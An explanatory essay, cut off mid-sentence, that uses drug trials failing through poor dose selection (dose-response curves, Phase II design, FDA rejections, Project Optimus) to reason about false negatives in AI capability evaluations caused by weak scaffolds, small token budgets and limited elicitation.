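# Drug trials that failed for want of the right dose, and what they suggest about under-elicited AI capability

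## What a failed drug trial and a failed AI test have in common

A clinical trial tests whether a drug works in people, and an AI capability test checks whether a model, the trained system behind a product such as a chatbot, can do a certain kind of task. Either can produce a false negative, which is a failed test of a drug that works or of a model that has the capability. A trial may use too low a dose or enroll patients who cannot respond to the drug. AI testers may cut the model off too early or leave it without a tool the task requires. Testing a model under conditions too weak to show a capability it has is called under-elicitation, and it is a common cause of false negatives in AI. Medicine has a much longer record of failed tests, and of second attempts after them, which might help AI testers judge how many of their own negative results are false.

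### Drug trials

Developers usually test a new drug in people in three phases. *§ 312.21 Phases of an investigation*, a US regulation in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal code), defines these phases, which may overlap but generally run in order. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to humans for the first time, typically to 20 to 80 volunteers or patients, to study how the body processes it and which side effects appear as the dose goes up. In Phase II, they run the first controlled studies of whether the drug helps people who have the disease, usually in no more than several hundred patients. In Phase III, they test it in several hundred to several thousand patients to gather the evidence on benefit and risk that doctors will later find on the label.

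Most dose finding, the trials and modelling that choose the dose for Phase III, happens in Phase II. *Derisking Phase II Clinical Trials in Heart Failure* (Mann, Felker and colleagues, 2025) describes the common split of Phase II into two parts. Phase IIa, with 50 to 100 patients in heart and circulation studies, is mainly for selecting the regimen, which includes the drug's schedule, duration, formulation and companion drugs. These groups are too small to show that patients live longer, so researchers mostly rely on blood markers and similar stand-ins. In Phase IIb, with 100 to 500 patients, researchers measure symptoms, disease progression or better-validated stand-ins.

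Phase II is also where the largest share of programmes ends. Mann and colleagues cite an industry analysis in which only 29% of programmes showed at this phase that the drug did what its developers intended, and about 21% of novel cardiovascular drugs passed Phase II. They add that once a company stops a programme at Phase II, nobody learns whether the drug would have succeeded in Phase III after some change to the protocol.

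A drug trial succeeds or fails on its primary endpoint, a measurement that the designers pick in advance, such as survival or the number of deaths and hospital admissions from heart disease. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* describes primary endpoints as the basis for concluding that a study met its objectives. Secondary endpoints can add to that picture. Designers choose the primary endpoint early because a trial with many measurements will probably show a difference on one of them by luck. Requiring an effect on each of several endpoints lowers the risk of approving a useless drug but raises the risk of missing a useful one.

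The development of serelaxin, a drug for acute heart failure, illustrates the trial phases. Mann and colleagues recount that researchers compared four doses with placebo in the Phase IIb trial and saw less breathlessness at 30 micrograms per kilogram per day. A Phase III trial with 1,161 patients then found an improvement on one breathlessness scale but not on another, and fewer deaths by day 180. The company ran another Phase III trial, with about 6,800 patients, to confirm the benefit. That trial missed both of its primary endpoints, cardiovascular death by day 180 and worsening heart failure by day 5.

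Phase III trials usually test only one or two fixed doses, mainly because each extra dose needs its own group of patients, large enough to distinguish the drug's effect from placebo. If a trial needs 2,000 patients per group (an invented figure), testing one dose against placebo takes 4,000 patients and testing three takes 8,000. FDA's *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994) gives this as the reason large trials have typically used a single dose. The guideline, which regulators and industry experts from the United States, Europe and Japan drew up together, also urges sponsors to consider testing more than one dose, perhaps by collecting less information on each patient.

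A more recent draft guideline, FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), leaves a little room for choosing a dose within Phase III. It describes a trial that starts with two doses and drops one partway through, as a way to settle a remaining doubt between two good candidates. But it expects the sponsor to have tested a wider range of doses beforehand, and warns that without that work the programme may never find an appropriate dose. A Phase III trial therefore mostly tests a drug at a dose already chosen, and measuring how the effect changes with dose (the dose-response curve) is left to earlier studies.

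A trial can be stopped early for futility, meaning that it has become unlikely to succeed. At a planned interim analysis, people with access to the accumulating results, often an independent committee, compare them with a rule that the designers wrote before the trial began, and recommend stopping if success looks unlikely. Stopping spares patients a treatment that is probably not helping them and saves money for other work. But the forecast applies to the trial as designed, so if the trial tested 10 milligrams, a futility stop is direct evidence about that dose and only indirect evidence about 30 milligrams.

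### AI capability tests

A capability test consists mainly of a model, a set of tasks, a scaffold, a token budget and a scoring rule. Suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into a poorly defended computer. They build 50 practice machines, hide a string of characters in each, and ask the model to retrieve the strings. The score is the number of strings it finds, such as 12 out of 50.

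Each part of an AI capability test involves choices that the final score does not show. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks these tests into their elements. The testers have to specify which model they used, including its version and whether anyone had fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower body of material). They choose the tasks, which may require picking an answer from a list or taking a long series of actions. They also fix what the paper calls the operational context: the settings, the available tools, the computing conditions and the limit on how much the model may process.

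Two of these choices, the scaffold and the token budget, come up constantly in arguments over negative results. A scaffold, which some sources call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A language model can only produce text by itself, but a scaffold can run that text as a command on a computer and return the output so that the model can correct itself. The token budget is the most text that the model may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It is the usual measure of test-time compute, the computing done while the model works on a task rather than during training. A model that needs 300,000 tokens to get into one of the practice machines will fail every time under a limit of 100,000, and it will score the same zero as a model that doesn't know how to begin.

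Elicitation means using prompting, tools, compute or fine-tuning to get a model to show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists several techniques for use after training: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into steps, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of many answers, scaffolds, and groups of model copies that criticise one another's work. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The same may not hold for a particular model or task, but if gains of that size are available, a test that omits these techniques could badly understate what the model can do.

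This is why people who run such tests separate performance from capability. Performance is what a model did under the conditions of one test, and capability is what it can do under the best conditions somebody could realistically arrange. Testers only observe performance and have to infer capability from it. What is realistic depends on who is using the model, so testers also have to choose which users to consider. The AI Security Institute, for example, also uses elicitation to simulate attackers who vary in skill, expertise and access to computing power. A model may be capable of an attack when a well-funded team uses it but not when a beginner does.

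### The two claims inside a negative result

FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) gives two possible explanations when a drug fails to beat placebo. Either the drug was ineffective, or the study could not tell an effective drug from placebo. The guideline calls a trial's ability to make that distinction assay sensitivity. Anyone who concludes from a failed trial that a drug does not work is therefore also claiming that the trial was adequate to detect an effect.

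Let *c* be a full set of test conditions, such as the dose, schedule and patients for a drug, or the prompt, scaffold and token budget for a model. Let *R*(*c*) be the true result under those conditions, and *C* the set of conditions worth considering, which excludes doses that patients cannot tolerate and budgets that nobody would pay for. Saying that the drug works, or that the model has the capability, means that *R*(*c*) clears some bar for at least one *c* in *C*. But a test samples only one set of conditions, *c*₀. If *R*(*c*₀) clears the bar, the drug works or the model has the capability. If it falls short, concluding that no *c* in *C* would clear the bar requires the further premise that if any conditions in *C* were good enough, *c*₀ would have been too. That premise is the claim of adequacy, and the failure itself does not support it.

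As the FDA guideline on control groups explains, a trial that finds a difference between two treatments has thereby shown that it could detect one. A failed trial generally contains no such proof. Similarly, when a model breaks into the practice machine, its success shows that the test could detect that ability, provided the model did not find the secret string by some shortcut.

A trial with 90% statistical power will still miss a real effect of the expected size by chance one time in ten. Adding patients reduces that risk, just as adding runs gives a steadier score for a model, but neither fixes a bad *c*₀. The last serelaxin trial had about 6,800 patients, so bad luck is not a very convincing explanation for its failure, but we can't conclude from the number of patients alone that the dose, the timing and the choice of patients were right. The comparison between drugs and AI is about false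 negatives caused by the wrong conditions rather than by chance.

The conditions can be wrong in many ways. The FDA guideline lists patients who skip their doses, patients who respond poorly to the drug, other medicines that interfere with it, patients who would have recovered anyway, and patients who never had the disease. It also tells readers to ask whether a treatment looks weaker only because its dose was too low. An AI test can go wrong in similar ways if the command line crashes, the budget runs out halfway, or the scoring program rejects a correct answer.

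For some diseases, even good trials of good drugs often fail. The guideline lists depression, anxiety, dementia, angina and seasonal allergies among the conditions where accepted drugs do not regularly beat placebo in well-controlled trials. The agency has no doubt that these drugs work, because each has succeeded in many trials. Someone who had seen only one of the failed trials could easily have concluded that the drug did not work.

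Many of the most important AI tests look for dangerous abilities, so a negative result is reassuring. The closest medical case is a trial meant to show that a drug does *not* cause some harm. The FDA guideline says such a trial has the same problem of assay sensitivity, because a finding of no harm can be interpreted only if we know the trial would have revealed the harm had the drug caused it. It says the trial should ordinarily include another drug known to cause the harm, as a check. A finding that a model cannot help with a cyberattack needs similar evidence that the test would have revealed the ability if the model had it.

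Elicitation can always continue with another prompt, another tool or a larger budget, but each attempt takes more time and money. Someone has to decide when repeated failure is good enough evidence that the model lacks the capability. That decision depends on how often models that failed a comparable test later passed a better one.

### The correspondences

The table matches each part of a drug trial with the part of an AI test that serves the same purpose. This pairing alone is not evidence that drugs and models fail equally often or for the same reasons.

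| Drug trial | AI capability test | How a false negative can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Token budget | Too little for the effect to appear |
| Regimen: schedule, duration, formulation, companion drugs | Scaffold: tools, memory, repeated attempts | Enough in total, but in a form that does not work |
| Patients in the trial | Models or tasks sampled | The effect exists, but not in this sample |
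| Target engagement | Evidence in the transcript that the model made a real attempt | Nobody checked whether the effect had a chance to appear |

The last row differs from the others because it concerns a check on the test, not an ingredient of it. Target engagement is evidence that a drug reached its biological target and acted on it. Mann and colleagues give the example of drugs that activate a signalling pathway involving nitric oxide, where researchers can measure a substance further down the pathway. If that substance changes but the patients get no better, the idea behind the drug looks doubtful. If it does not change, perhaps too little of the drug arrived, and the trial may have barely tested the idea.

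For a model, the nearest equivalent is the transcript, which records what it wrote, the commands it ran and their output. A model that explored the practice machine, tried several sensible attacks and ran out of ideas failed differently from one that refused the request, misread the instructions or reached its token limit while still making progress.

Markers can be misleading, though, particularly when they are not specific to the drug's target. Mann and colleagues describe two trials in which the heart-failure drug empagliflozin did not change NT-proBNP, a blood marker researchers often use as a stand-in for benefit. But in two Phase III trials, the same drug significantly reduced a combined measure of cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions for heart failure.

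## How a dose is chosen before Phase III, and how the choice goes wrong

Developers choose a Phase III dose by narrowing a range. In Phase I, they use healthy volunteers to set an upper limit on the dose and to measure exposure, meaning how much of the drug circulates in the body and for how long. The volunteers don't have the disease, so in Phase IIa researchers look for some sign of benefit in patients at a dose the volunteers tolerated. In Phase IIb, they compare several doses, and the developer weighs benefit against side effects to choose one or two doses for Phase III.

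### Learning and confirming

In 1997 the pharmacologist Lewis Sheiner described this sequence as two cycles of learning and confirming. In the first cycle, developers learn which dose people tolerate, then confirm that it shows promise in patients. In the second, they learn how benefit and harm change across many doses, then confirm in a large trial that the best dose is worth taking (summarised in Lyauk, Jonker and Lund, 2019, *Dose Finding in the Clinical Development*).

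Learning trials and confirming trials need different designs. A learning trial measures how the effect changes with dose, so it needs many doses over a wide range. A confirming trial checks whether a chosen dose beats the control, and in Sheiner's pure form it has only one active dose. Sheiner thought companies concentrated on confirming because approval depended on it. A company that starts confirming too early can end up testing the wrong dose, even if the trial is very well run.

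Lyauk and colleagues checked how closely successful drugs had followed the scheme. They read the FDA review files for 57 drugs that the agency approved between February 2015 and February 2017, covering 60 development programmes and 303 relevant trials. Of the 56 programmes whose path they could reconstruct, 24 (43%) went straight from the first trial in patients to confirmatory trials. In 29 programmes, the developer tested more than one dose in the confirmatory trials, but only 7 of the 29 won approval for more than one. Lyauk and colleagues take this as a sign that many companies were still learning at the confirming stage.

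Cancer drugs, which made up 19 of the 60 programmes, complicate the count because the reviewers classed their Phase II trials as confirmatory. The sample also includes only approved drugs, so we can't use it to estimate how often limited dose finding causes a drug to fail, although it does show that many drugs succeed despite it.

### The dose-response curve

Pharmacologists often describe the relation between dose and effect with the Emax model:

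E(d) = E0 + Emax·d^h / (ED50^h + d^h)

Here d is the dose and E(d) is the average response at that dose. E0 is the response without the drug, estimated from a placebo group. Emax is the most the drug can add to that response at any dose. ED50 is the dose that produces half of Emax. The exponent h, often called the Hill coefficient, sets how steeply the effect rises around the ED50.

Suppose that h is 1 and that a drug can improve a symptom score by at most 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary between patients). The company believes its chosen dose is four times the ED50, so it expects an effect of 0.30 × 4/5, or 0.24 standard deviations. For 90% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the trial needs 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / 0.24², or about 365, patients per arm.

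But the company has misjudged the ED50, and its chosen dose is only half the true value. The effect is therefore 0.30 × 0.5/1.5, or 0.10, and the same trial has about 27% power. Nearly three in four such trials would fail, although the drug works. The table gives the effect and the trial's power at other doses.

| Dose, as a multiple of the ED50 | Effect over placebo, in standard deviations | Power with 365 patients per arm |
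|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 77% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 90% |
| 8 | 0.27 | 95% |

The company could restore 90% power at the lowest dose by enrolling about 2,100 patients per arm, but it would be confirming an effect less than half the size of the one a higher dose could have given. A steeper curve makes the mistake worse. With h at 3, a dose of half the ED50 gives an effect of only 0.03, and the trial has about 7% power.

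Raising the dose from four to eight times the ED50 adds less than 0.03. This is the plateau, the range in which a higher dose improves the result little or not at all. A developer usually wants a dose near its lower end, where patients get most of the benefit without extra side effects.

### Too few doses, too close together

A Phase IIb trial can locate the plateau only if its doses are far enough apart. If researchers test the drug from the example at a quarter, three-eighths and half of its ED50, the effects are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. In groups of 50 patients, random variation would hide differences that small. The researchers might reasonably report that the dose makes no difference and choose the most convenient one for Phase III.

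At a 2014 workshop of the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the European Union, participants recommended testing at least four doses over at least a tenfold range. Lyauk and colleagues found that only 9 of 46 exploratory dose-ranging trials met that standard. About half tested two or three doses over a range no wider than fivefold.

The review files also offer some evidence that the range of doses tested affects whether developers find a relation between dose and benefit. In the 13 programmes where exploratory trials revealed a relation, the median design had four doses over a 15-fold range. In the five where they revealed none, the median was three doses over a fourfold range. This evidence is fairly weak, because the programmes are few and the drugs differ in many other ways, but it matches what we would expect from the Emax model.

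Trials in children have run into the same difficulty. Vermeulen, van den Anker and colleagues (2016), in *How to optimise drug study design*, point to several failed trials of blood-pressure drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1998 and 2005. An earlier analysis of those failures recommended that future trials test a much wider range of doses, from below the adult minimum to at least twice the adult maximum, adjusted for body size. Vermeulen and colleagues are more cautious about those limits but agree that trials need a wide range of exposure. They also warn against scaling an adult dose by weight alone, because a child's organs do not process drugs in proportion to size.

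Researchers often have decent reasons for testing a narrow range of doses. Ethics boards and patients hesitate to accept doses that probably won't help, and toxicity limits how high the doses can go. Researchers can instead raise each patient's dose gradually, which Vermeulen and colleagues recommend for long-lasting conditions such as epilepsy, where responses vary widely between patients. Sheiner accepted this method for measuring a dose-response curve only if patients show the full effect of each dose before the next one and no effect carries over.

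### Comparing doses in pairs or fitting a curve

Researchers can also waste good data by testing each dose against placebo separately. In the example, a group of 50 patients on four times the ED50 has only a 22% chance of doing significantly better than 50 patients on placebo, at the usual 5% level. If the developer advances whichever dose reaches significance, the choice will depend heavily on luck.

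In *The Future Place Of Modeling In Drug Development*, Sheiner contrasts two assumptions behind these analyses. One is that the effect follows a smooth curve that levels off as the dose rises. The other is that each dose can have any effect, whatever happened at similar doses. Pairwise tests make the second assumption, though few pharmacologists would believe that the effect of 20 milligrams tells us nothing about the effect of 25.

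MCP-Mod (multiple comparison procedures and modelling) uses the relationship between responses at different doses. As *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* describes it, statisticians start before the trial by writing down several plausible dose-response curves, because nobody yet knows the true shape. One may rise in a straight line, another may level off early, and a third may stay flat before it climbs.

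After the trial, the statisticians first test whether the response changes with dose. For each candidate curve, they compute a weighted sum of the group averages, with weights chosen to make the sum large if the results follow that curve's shape. They use a stricter significance threshold because they are testing several shapes. If at least one passes, they fit the best candidate or average over several, and read off the dose that should give the effect they want. That dose may lie between two that the trial tested.

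*Efficacy and safety of eliapixant in endometriosis-associated pelvic pain* describes a Phase IIb trial that used the method. The researchers specified four candidate curves and planned for 50 patients per dose group, expecting about 90% power to detect a dose-response relation. They accepted a one-sided error rate of 10%, which is looser than a confirmatory trial would allow but sensible for a learning trial.

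MCP-Mod can still produce a false negative. Its first step tries to reject the hypothesis that all groups have the same average response (*Randomization‐Based Inference for MCP‐Mod*). If a trial has no placebo group and all its doses lie on the plateau, that hypothesis is nearly true even if the drug works very well. The method also provides little information about doses far outside the tested range.

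Few developers seem to have used such methods when they could help most. Lyauk and colleagues found a model-based analysis of dose and response in only 2 of the 60 sets of review files. Companies may have done other analyses without reporting them to the FDA, and Lyauk and colleagues did find 33 published models for these drugs. But 27 of those models used data from confirmatory trials, which were run after the developer had chosen the dose.

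### Markers that level off too early

The blood markers that Phase II teams rely on may level off at a lower dose than the clinical benefit does. Suppose the ED50 is 10 milligrams for the marker and 80 for the benefit. At 40 milligrams, the marker reaches 80% of its maximum, and doubling the dose would add only nine percentage points. A team watching the marker would probably choose 40 milligrams, but that is half the ED50 for the benefit, so the Phase III trial would have 27% power.

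Target engagement has a similar weakness, because developers may not know how much of it a drug needs. Mayawala and de Alwis (2022), in *Dose Finding in Oncology*, report that developers of antibodies that block their target generally aim to occupy at least 90% of it. For bispecific T-cell engagers, which bring immune cells into contact with cancer cells, the right level is mostly unknown. They cite an FDA review in which 67% of these drugs reached their highest tolerable dose while engaging less than 10% of the target.

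Researchers also have to consider where in the body they measure engagement and how long it lasts. Rovalpituzumab tesirine, an antibody that carries a poison into cancer cells, was so toxic that patients typically received two doses six weeks apart. Mayawala and de Alwis suspect that, on this schedule, the drug engaged its target in the tumours too little over time. In Phase III, patients on the drug had a 46% higher rate of death than those on standard care. A better schedule might have helped, but the toxicity may have ruled one out, so the trial doesn't show that a good drug failed because of its dose.

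### Doses that are too high

Cancer patients sometimes get too little of a drug. Fulvestrant, a breast-cancer treatment, later did better at twice its original dose. But oncology's traditional method tends to set doses too high. Researchers look for the maximum tolerated dose by treating a few patients at a time and raising the dose until too many have severe reactions. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) describes the 3 + 3 design as one of the standard ways to do this. Three patients receive a dose. If none has a severe reaction, the next three get a higher dose, and if one does, three more get the same dose. If two or more patients have severe reactions, researchers judge the dose too high.

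The groups are so small that they give only a rough estimate of the dose patients can tolerate. A dose that would cause a severe reaction in 30% of patients has a 34% chance of causing none in the first three. The method also doesn't take into account whether the drug is working.

Companies have often taken newer cancer drugs into the trials that support approval at the maximum tolerated dose, or at the highest dose they had tried. FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) traces this practice to older chemotherapy drugs, which had steep dose-response curves and harmed healthy cells along with cancerous ones. Patients with no good alternative accepted a lot of toxicity. Many newer drugs act on a particular molecular pathway, and their effect plateaus well below the maximum tolerated dose. Patients may take them for years, so even mild diarrhoea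 can lead them to stop if it persists.

An excessive dose can also cause a false negative. In the earlier example, doubling the dose from four to eight times the ED50 raises the effect from 0.24 to 0.27. Suppose a fifth of the patients on the higher dose quit almost immediately and get no benefit, while everyone on the lower dose continues. The main analysis normally includes the people who quit, so the average effect in the higher-dose group falls to 0.21 and the power drops to 82%. The higher dose loses its advantage once more than a tenth of its patients quit. FDA also warns that adverse reactions sometimes shorten survival.

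Early data can favour too high a dose, as they did for Merck's cancer drug pembrolizumab. In one group of melanoma patients, tumours shrank in 14% of those given 2 milligrams per kilogram every three weeks, 33% of those given 10 milligrams per kilogram every three weeks, and 56% of those given 10 milligrams per kilogram every two weeks. These patients had not been assigned to doses at random, according to Mayawala and de Alwis, who work for Merck. When researchers later did assign doses at random, they found no advantage in exceeding a fixed dose equivalent to 2 milligrams per kilogram every three weeks. The early trend probably came from differences between the patients at each dose, or from chance.

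### Haste

Many companies know how to find a better dose but decide it isn't worth the delay. Mayawala and de Alwis explain that a randomised comparison takes more patients and time, and that a company has little reason to test a lower dose if the higher one is good enough for approval. Since companies mostly price drugs by the amount in each dose, a successful test of a lower dose can also cost them money. In an informal search covering a decade of immune-based cancer antibodies, they found only one whose registered dose was supported by a randomised dose-finding study, Merck's own pembrolizumab.

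Regulators tolerated this for a long time. Mark Ratain, a cancer pharmacologist at the University of Chicago, told Precision Oncology News that the FDA "gave oncology a pass" because patients needed drugs quickly and people believed that more was better (*FDA guiding industry to optimize cancer drug dosing in precision oncology era*). Another reason, Lyauk and colleagues suggested in 2019, was that developers had been learning from a biased record. The FDA published the files of approved drugs, including those with limited dose finding, but at that time usually kept its reasons for refusing a drug confidential.

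Antonijevic and colleagues simulated how dose selection in Phase II affects success in Phase III, counting a drug programme as successful only if it produced two positive Phase III trials. Lyauk and colleagues cite simulations of this kind in which programmes with two active doses in Phase III succeeded more often than programmes with one.

In the worked example, adding a second arm at four times the ED50 raises the trial's power from 27% to at least 84%, even with each dose tested at the 2.5% level to allow for having two chances. But the extra arm needs another 365 patients, and some people will receive a dose that barely works. The second dose also helps only if one of the two is about right, and the company has to learn from Phase II roughly what the right dose is.

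The two-trial rule increases the effect of a bad dose on a programme's chance of success. Two independent trials with 90% power both succeed 81% of the time, but with 27% power, as at the bad dose in the example, both succeed only 7% of the time. According to BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026), FDA announced in February 2026 that it would by default require one well-run trial, along with confirmatory evidence such as data on how the drug works. Simulations that assumed the old rule may therefore understate success rates for programmes that need only one trial, though a single trial at the bad dose would still succeed only 27% of the time.

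### Project Optimus

FDA's cancer centre launched Project Optimus in 2021 to move oncology away from the maximum tolerated dose. The agency's current guidance, issued in August 2024, replaced a January 2023 draft (FDA, 2024). FDA recommends that companies compare several dosages before they apply for approval, preferably by assigning patients to them at random. It asks companies to consider tumour response, drug levels in the blood, and how often patients interrupt or stop treatment, as well as the most severe reactions. These recommendations also apply to companies in the agency's accelerated programmes.

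These are recommendations, and companies may propose another approach. But FDA can put a trial on hold if the company has not justified the dose, and it can demand further work after approval. When it approved Amgen's lung-cancer drug sotorasib at 960 milligrams, it required the company to compare that dose with 240 milligrams.

The recommended comparisons can be fairly small. FDA says they do not need enough patients to prove that one dosage is better than another, or that the two are equally good. This makes them affordable, but they can miss a real difference in benefit. If tumours shrink in 30% of patients at each of two doses, with 40 patients per dose, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 20 percentage points either side of zero. A company that chose the lower dose for its milder side effects could unknowingly give up a good deal of benefit. Mayawala and de Alwis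 suggest looking at how tumour size changes with drug exposure across all the patients, which uses more of the information than comparing two response rates.

They also think that cancer trials at this stage should include only doses that researchers expect to be on the plateau, so that researchers don't knowingly give any patient too little. This conflicts with the European workshop's advice to cover a tenfold range. Their approach worked for pembrolizumab, where modelling predicted the dose that would saturate the target, and a randomised comparison with a dose five times higher supported the prediction. The prediction is more likely to be wrong for a less well understood drug, and comparing two doses that are close together might not reveal the error.

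A shortage of statistical methods doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Riviere and colleagues collected 722 papers on the design of early cancer trials, and about 68% proposed a new design or extended an old one. The FDA's advice has been slower to change. Its January 2026 draft guidance covers Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier evidence with new data. Mukherjee (2026), in *Bayesian Approaches in Drug Development*, found that the guidance's section on cancer doses gives most of its practical detail to designs that look for the maximum tolerated dose. These designs track only toxicity, so they cannot identify the dose with the best balance of benefit and harm.

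Practice may be changing faster. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* reports that the share of early cancer protocols with a formal plan for optimising the dose rose from under 20% in 2021 to a majority by 2024. It attributes the rise to the final guidance, but earlier pressure from FDA probably explains more of it, because the guidance appeared only in August 2024. A formal plan can still be weak. In September 2025, FDA began a research project on dose selection and acknowledged that nobody yet knows how best to run randomised trials for selecting a dose.

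## How many late-stage failures were due to dose

*Modern Approaches to Clinical Trials Using SAS*, a textbook on trial design, calls poor dose selection a well-known problem of failed Phase III programmes, but says that "the exact numbers are unknown". It presents the link between poor dose selection and the high failure rate only as a common belief, which covers doses that are too high as well as too low. People who design trials often blame the wrong dose for many Phase III failures, and this seems natural because many companies test few doses over a narrow range.

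The trade press repeats the claim without numbers. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Phase III Trial Failures* (2016), two executives at PAREXEL, a company that runs trials for drug developers, sort the explanations offered at a 2014 seminar into six groups, one of which is dose selection. They don't estimate how many failures belong in each group. They also write that about half of Phase III trials fail, but one of their two sources is a study of applications to the FDA rather than of Phase III trials. Industry data in the article show that 33% of drugs fail between Phase III and an application, or 39% of drugs with a new active ingredient.

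Directly measuring the share of late-stage failures due to dose would require retesting a set of drugs that failed in Phase III, each at a better dose. Companies rarely pay for that, so researchers have instead counted the reasons regulators and companies gave for failures, or the doses that changed after approval.

### Applications that the FDA turned down

The figure closest to the claim comes from FDA files. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya, 2014) examined 302 new drugs, excluding biologics, first submitted for approval between October 2000 and September 2012. The FDA approved 151 on the first review and turned down the other 151. Uncertainty about the dose was among the reasons for 24 of those rejections (15.9%).

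A drug counted among the 24 if the FDA could not settle on a suitable dose for the label, usually because the company had tested too few doses. In some cases there was too little evidence for the proposed dose, or the same dose had given conflicting results in different studies. In others, higher doses caused more harm, and a lower dose looked as if it might work. Those companies had chosen too high a dose, so not all of the 24 failed because patients got too little. Most of the drugs for which the FDA wanted other doses tested were for long-lasting conditions, including three for seizures and two for asthma.

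The sample also leaves out most of the drugs that the claim is about. Companies normally apply for approval when they think their trials have succeeded, so they seldom submit a drug that plainly failed in Phase III. And since Sacks and colleagues recorded every important deficiency in the FDA's letters, a drug with an uncertain dose may have had other problems that would have blocked approval anyway.

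The FDA later approved 71 of the 151 drugs, with a median delay of 435 days. Those 71 include drugs whose only problem was, for example, manufacturing, so the total doesn't show how many of the dose problems were fixable. Sacks and colleagues counted doubt about the dose as both a safety and an efficacy deficiency, so all 24 drugs with that problem should be among the 41 that had both kinds of deficiency. Of the 71 drugs approved later, 28 had an efficacy deficiency, and about 15 of those had no safety deficiency, which leaves 13 with both. So the FDA later approved at most 13 of the 24, and possibly far fewer. Some of the 13 may have needed more safety data rather than a different dose.

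The count also depends on how strict the reviewers were. Cancer drugs had the highest approval rate on first review, at 72%, although dose finding in oncology was known to be weak. If the FDA was lenient about cancer doses, as Ratain claimed, some badly dosed cancer drugs would have been approved and so not counted among the 24. Sacks and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective way to determine why a drug failed and relied on the consensus of experienced FDA reviewers. They did, however, have access to the agency's letters, which outsiders mostly could not see.

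In the same files, eleven drugs (7.3%) failed because the people in the trials did not resemble the people likely to use the drug. This is a problem with the test, but it does not necessarily mean that the trial missed an effect. The drug may have worked in the patients who took it, and the FDA may have doubted that the result would apply to the likely users.

For another 17 drugs (11.3%), the benefit was inconsistent. It typically appeared only in some studies, at some sites, or in subgroups that the researchers had not planned to analyse. Some of these drugs may have worked for a subset of patients, but chance can produce the same pattern. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly beneficial in each of ten independent subgroups, it has about a 22% chance of seeming to work in at least one.

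Twenty drugs had unsatisfactory endpoints, and in some of these cases researchers measured the outcome too early to see the full effect. We shouldn't add these counts to get a total for bad test conditions, because one drug can appear in several of them.

### Drugs that failed in pivotal trials

*Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (Hwang, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) covers a more relevant group: 640 new drugs, biologics and vaccines that entered pivotal trials (those designed to support approval) between 1998 and 2008. About 95% were in Phase III. The researchers used two commercial databases to follow the products to the end of 2015, and looked for the reasons behind each failure in sources such as regulatory filings, press releases and investor calls.

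Of the 640 products, 344 did not get approval from any regulator. Lack of efficacy accounted for 195 of these failures (57%), safety for 59 (17%), and commercial or other reasons for 74 (22%). Hwang and colleagues found no reason for the remaining 16.

"Lack of efficacy" covers both inert drugs and good drugs tested at too low a dose, like the one in the earlier worked example, where a trial at half the drug's ED50 had only 27% power. The category can also include drugs that work but are no better than existing treatments. *Drug repurposing*, a systematic review of why companies shelve drugs, gives the example of Thymitaq, a cancer drug that was clearly active in studies. Its developer dropped it because it was not sufficiently better than the alternatives to justify the investment.

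Efficacy and safety both depend on the dose, so these categories don't show whether a drug failed because of its intrinsic properties or its dose. Some commentators read too much into them. Drug Discovery Trends' *Why do drugs in development fail in clinical trials* reports that 44% of the drugs discontinued in Phase III lacked efficacy and 24% had safety problems, and infers from this that most failures "likely reflect intrinsic properties of the study drug".

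If companies reported their reasons correctly, the 57% is still an upper limit on the share of failures due to too low a dose. Drugs that failed on safety may have failed because the dose was too high, so the upper limit for dose errors in either direction is about 74%.

However, companies may not have reported their reasons correctly, because they might prefer to describe a disappointing result as a commercial decision. Hwang and colleagues found results in peer-reviewed journals for only 138 of the 344 failed products, and for 6 of the 74 that failed for commercial reasons. For most of these failures, outsiders have no journal article they could use to start checking the dose.

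A rival explanation is that companies often choose the wrong biological target. *Why Products Fail in Phase III* (In Vivo, 2006) reported that half of the small-molecule drugs that failed pivotal trials could not beat placebo, and that the best predictor of failure was a novel mechanism of action. But a company working on a new target has no earlier drug to show how strongly its own must act on that target, so novelty also makes a dosing mistake more likely. Novelty may matter less than the article suggests. More than half of the products in Hwang and colleagues' sample acted on novel pathways, yet the factors most strongly associated with approval were rare-disease status, whether the drug treated cancer, and company size.

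### Phase II failures at Pfizer and AstraZeneca

In 2012, Morgan and colleagues reviewed 44 Pfizer programmes that had reached a decision in Phase II between 2005 and 2009. *Pharmacodynamic Biomarkers for Emerging LRRK2 Therapeutics* (Kelly and West, 2020) reports that only 32% of them had a positive outcome. Most of the failures were for lack of efficacy. But *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* reports that in 43% of cases it was impossible to tell whether the programme had adequately tested the idea that acting on the drug's target would help patients.

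The usual wording of this result is unclear about whether the 43% is a share of all 44 programmes or only of the failures. The figures fit both readings, because a 32% success rate means 14 positive programmes and 30 others, and both 19 out of 44 and 13 out of 30 come to 43%.

If the figure is 13 out of 30, fewer than half of the failures were unclear tests. If it is 19 out of 44, most of the 19 were presumably failures, because a positive result is some evidence that the mechanism got a fair test. Unclear tests could then make up as much as 63% of the failures. Kelly and West write that nearly all the terminated programmes failed to test the mechanism adequately, which is hard to reconcile with either figure.

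Morgan and colleagues proposed three conditions for an adequate test, which they called the three pillars of survival:

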